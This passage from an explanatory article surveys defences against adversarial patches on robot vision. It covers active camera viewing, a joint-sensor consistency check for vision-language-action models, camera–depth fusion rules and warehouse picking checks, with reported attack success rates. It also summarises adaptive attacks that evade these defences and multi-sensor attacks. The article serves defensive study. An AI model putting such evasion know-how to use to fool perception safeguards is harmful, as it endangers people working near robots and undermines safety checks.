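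The researchers trained the system on patches of random colours so that it would not depend on one type of attack. They limited it to four views and tested it only in simulation. The main test was face recognition, where the patches made the software mistake one person for another or fail to match two images of the same person.

In one comparison, they left out the trained networks, moved the camera at random and combined the results of an ordinary face recogniser. Patches computed for a single view succeeded only 4.2% of the time, compared with 100% without the extra views. But patches computed to work across many viewpoints still succeeded 76.8% of the time. An attacker can therefore prepare for extra views, largely by using expectation over transformation, which attackers already use for printed patches. With both trained networks, the success rate of the many-view patches fell to 7.2%.

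The gain was smaller in a driving simulation, where patches on billboards caused a Mask R-CNN detector to miss vehicles. The detector's mean average precision was 46.6 without patches and between 30.6 and 34.2 with them. Active viewing raised the score with patches to about 39 for each of three attacks, recovering roughly half of the loss. Local Gradients Smoothing, which needs no camera movement, reached 36 to 38.

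### Learning the movements by trial and error

The first system sometimes returned to viewpoints it had already tried, because it planned only one step ahead. It also needed a simulator through which the software could calculate slopes, and a real robot's surroundings don't provide these. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, instead used reinforcement learning, in which the software tries movements and receives a reward for useful ones:

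$$r_t = L_{t-1}-\gamma L_t$$

*L* is the answer's error after each look, and γ is a factor slightly below 1. If a movement reduces the error from 2.0 to 1.2 and γ is 0.95, the reward is 2.0 − 0.95 × 1.2 = 0.86. Rewarding only lower uncertainty worked less well, which the researchers attribute to confident but wrong answers.

The test on scanned objects most closely resembles product recognition. It used 1,192 objects in 176 classes, each with a patch covering 20% of its bounding box in the front view. The camera could move up to 90 degrees to either side and from level to directly overhead. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

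| Test | No defence | First system | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face mistaken for another, many-view patch | 89.0% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Face not matched, many-view patch | 98.0% | 13.7% | 13.5% |
| Face not matched, strongest adaptive attack | 100% | 22.1% | 14.4% |
| Object misclassified, many-view patch | 96.2% | Not tested | 4.3% |
| Object misclassified, adaptive attack | 100% | Not tested | 29.0% |

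On faces, the newer system was no better against many-view patches. Its advantage under adaptive attack was measured on about 100 pairs of faces, too few to be certain of the difference. On objects, the adaptive attack succeeded nearly seven times as often as the ordinary one, but active viewing still did better than the passive defences in the same test. The adaptive attack succeeded 57.0% of the time against SAC and 90.5% against PAD.

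The true success rate of an adaptive attack could be higher. The attacker averaged over random camera movements instead of the ones the system would choose, because computing gradients through all 16 views of the face-recognition system took too much memory. More views don't help if the patch hides the feature that identifies the object. In one failure, a patch covered the face of a green doll, and the software classified the doll as broccoli from every view.

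Yang and colleagues also tested vehicle detection in simulation. Patches reduced average precision from 81.0 to between 28.5 and 38.9 without a defence, but it stayed at about 82 with the active system. However, the same 41 vehicle models appeared in training and testing, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar objects. A warehouse that adds new products every week would need tests on objects that weren't used in training.

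The researchers restricted the camera's angles in the face tests so that the system couldn't succeed by turning until the patch was out of view. For a real robot, that may be the best response if a patch covers only one side of a carton. The restriction therefore makes the tests harder than some real situations, although a bin wall or a neighbouring carton can also limit a real camera's angles.

Moving the camera takes more time than processing the images. The face system needed 11.5 ms of computation for each instance, while an arm might take 0.4 seconds to reach a new viewpoint. At that speed, three extra views would take 1.2 seconds, a third of the time available for each item at 1,000 picks an hour. An operator could reserve extra views for doubtful detections, but a successful hiding attack leaves no bounding box to trigger them, so something other than the detector has to signal that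 an item is missing.

### Comparing the image with the arm's joints

Robots that turn images directly into movements can use their joint sensors to check what the camera shows. A patch can change how the arm appears to a vision-language-action model, but it can't change the angles measured at the joints. Wang, Xu and Li (2026) used this difference to detect patches in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*.

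They had found that patches that work across many tasks tend to disturb the model's representation of the robot itself. Some create features resembling a second arm at the patch, and others suppress the features of the real arm. The defence calculates where the arm should appear from its joint angles, its known shape and the camera's position. It then measures how far the robot-like features lie from that area:

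$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,d_k^2}$$

For each image region *k*, *w* is its share of the robot-like features and *d* is its distance from the nearest region where the arm should be. If all the features lie on the arm, *D* is 0. If 60% of them lie on a patch 8 regions away, *D* is √(0.6 × 64), or about 6.2. When *D* exceeds a threshold, the software finds the regions that contribute most to the mismatch and stops the model from using them, but leaves the arm's region in place.

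In simulation, OpenVLA without the defence completed at most 10% of its tasks in any suite, whichever of the seven kinds of patch was in view. Wang and colleagues report that the defence detected attacks more accurately than the existing methods they compared it with, significantly raised the success rate under attack, and was effective on a real arm. They also tried two adaptive attacks, one that preserved the robot's features and one that kept *D* low, and report that both made the patch less effective.

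The method needs no extra sensor or retraining, but it requires a calibrated camera that can see the arm. It checks only the arm's position, so it would probably miss a patch that hid a bottle from a separate object detector without creating or suppressing robot-like features.

### When two sensors disagree

A depth sensor can reveal an object that a colour camera misses, because a flat print adds almost no shape. Whether this helps depends on how the software combines the sensors' data. *SoK*, a review of attacks on road vehicles (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), distinguishes early fusion, which merges the measurements before detection, from late fusion, which merges the results of separate detectors.

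Late fusion is easier to analyse. Suppose a patch makes the camera miss an item 69.1% of the time, the depth sensor misses it 5% of the time, and the errors are independent. Another patch makes the camera report a false item 24% of the time, while the depth sensor reports one 2% of the time.

| Rule | Real item missed | False item accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 69.1% | 24.0% |
| Accept an item if either sensor reports it | 3.5% | 25.5% |
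| Accept an item only if both sensors report it | 70.6% | 0.5% |

Neither rule protects against both attacks. A mobile robot could brake if either sensor reports an obstacle, while an arm could require both sensors to agree before closing its gripper. Early fusion has no such rule, and a patch may still fool a network that has learned to rely mainly on colour.

The main objection is that an attacker can target both sensors. *Navigating Threats*, a 2024 survey, describes a 3D-printed object whose shape misleads a camera and a laser sensor at the same time, and reports that tests with real devices confirmed the effect. Another design in the survey combines smooth metal to deflect radar, a colour patch for the camera and reflective material for the laser. The calculation assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent, and these attacks violate that assumption.

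More recent physical evidence is limited. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) reports that objects designed in simulation also worked in the real world, but only against laser-based detection. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and found that only a few attacked sensor fusion and real-world testing was limited. Their own attack combined an infrared laser with false laser returns to create phantom objects, but they ran it only in simulation. They also excluded warehouse and household robots, which often have simpler sensors than cars.

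A second sensor still makes the attack more expensive. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) notes that camera patches are cheap, while altering laser measurements usually takes laser equipment or an industrial 3D printer. But not every extra sensor is hard to disturb. Modas and colleagues describe a device that hides objects from ultrasonic sensors by emitting sound near the sensors' resonant frequency. A parcel's sender could more easily change the shape of the box than place such a device inside a warehouse.

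### Checks before and after the pick

The operator of a picking cell often knows what should be in the bin and how much it weighs, information that a road vehicle lacks. The table lists checks that could use this information or limit the harm.

| Check | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Depth shape against expected size | A hidden item that rises above the bin floor, a false item on an empty surface, or a wrong position | Flat envelopes, touching items and products of similar shape |
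| Weight after lifting | An empty grip, two items lifted together or a product of the wrong weight | Products of equal weight and items never lifted |
| Barcode scan | A wrong product | Items without a readable code and items never lifted |
| Stock count | An item left in a bin that the camera reports as empty | Wrong products, and errors in the stock record itself |
| Hand detection | A grasp aimed at a hand | A hand that the detector also misses |
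| Limits on force and speed | None, but they reduce injury | A wrong grasp carried out gently |

The first four are ordinary engineering checks, and no test of them against patches has been reported, so their value here is inferred from what they measure. A scale doesn't use the camera image, so a printed pattern can't affect it directly. If an altering patch produces the chosen label in 10% of picks and one wrong product in ten has nearly the right weight, about 1% of picks would pass with the wrong item. An attacker who can choose the false label could choose a product of the same weight, and the scale would then miss the error. A barcode could still distinguish the two products, unless the attacker had covered or replaced it.

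Of these checks, a stock count is the most useful for items that the arm never lifted. If the record lists 12 items, the robot has removed 11 and the camera system detects no items in the bin, the software can try another view or call a person. This works for storage bins with known contents. For mixed parcels on a belt, a light barrier could count parcels entering and leaving the cell, but it might count touching parcels as one.

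The last two checks have some experimental evidence, but neither has stopped an attack in the published trials described here. The card-picking arm's limits on force and speed did not stop its gripper from closing on a person's hand. The protective pattern that Li, Beuran and Chong tested relied on hand detection, but no attacker tried to mislead the detector. A patch on a sleeve or glove could fool a camera-based hand filter, whereas a contact sensor would not depend on the image.

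### What the safety rules require

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robots and one for complete robot applications and cells. It requires safety functions, such as emergency stops and speed limits, to meet stated levels of reliability when faults occur. It also adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. ISO's public summaries of the two parts do not mention manipulated sensor input.

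The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to design control systems so that hardware or logic faults do not create a hazardous situation. Where the risks justify it, the systems must also withstand outside influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. Separate provisions cover accidental or intentional corruption of safety-critical software and data.

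The Regulation does not specifically mention manipulated sensor input. A patch leaves the software and stored data intact, so the provisions on corruption fit it poorly. The wording on malicious attempts may be broad enough to cover a patch that makes a robot arm grip a person's hand. A patch that only makes the arm skip a parcel or send the wrong shampoo would normally fall outside these rules, because it puts nobody in danger.
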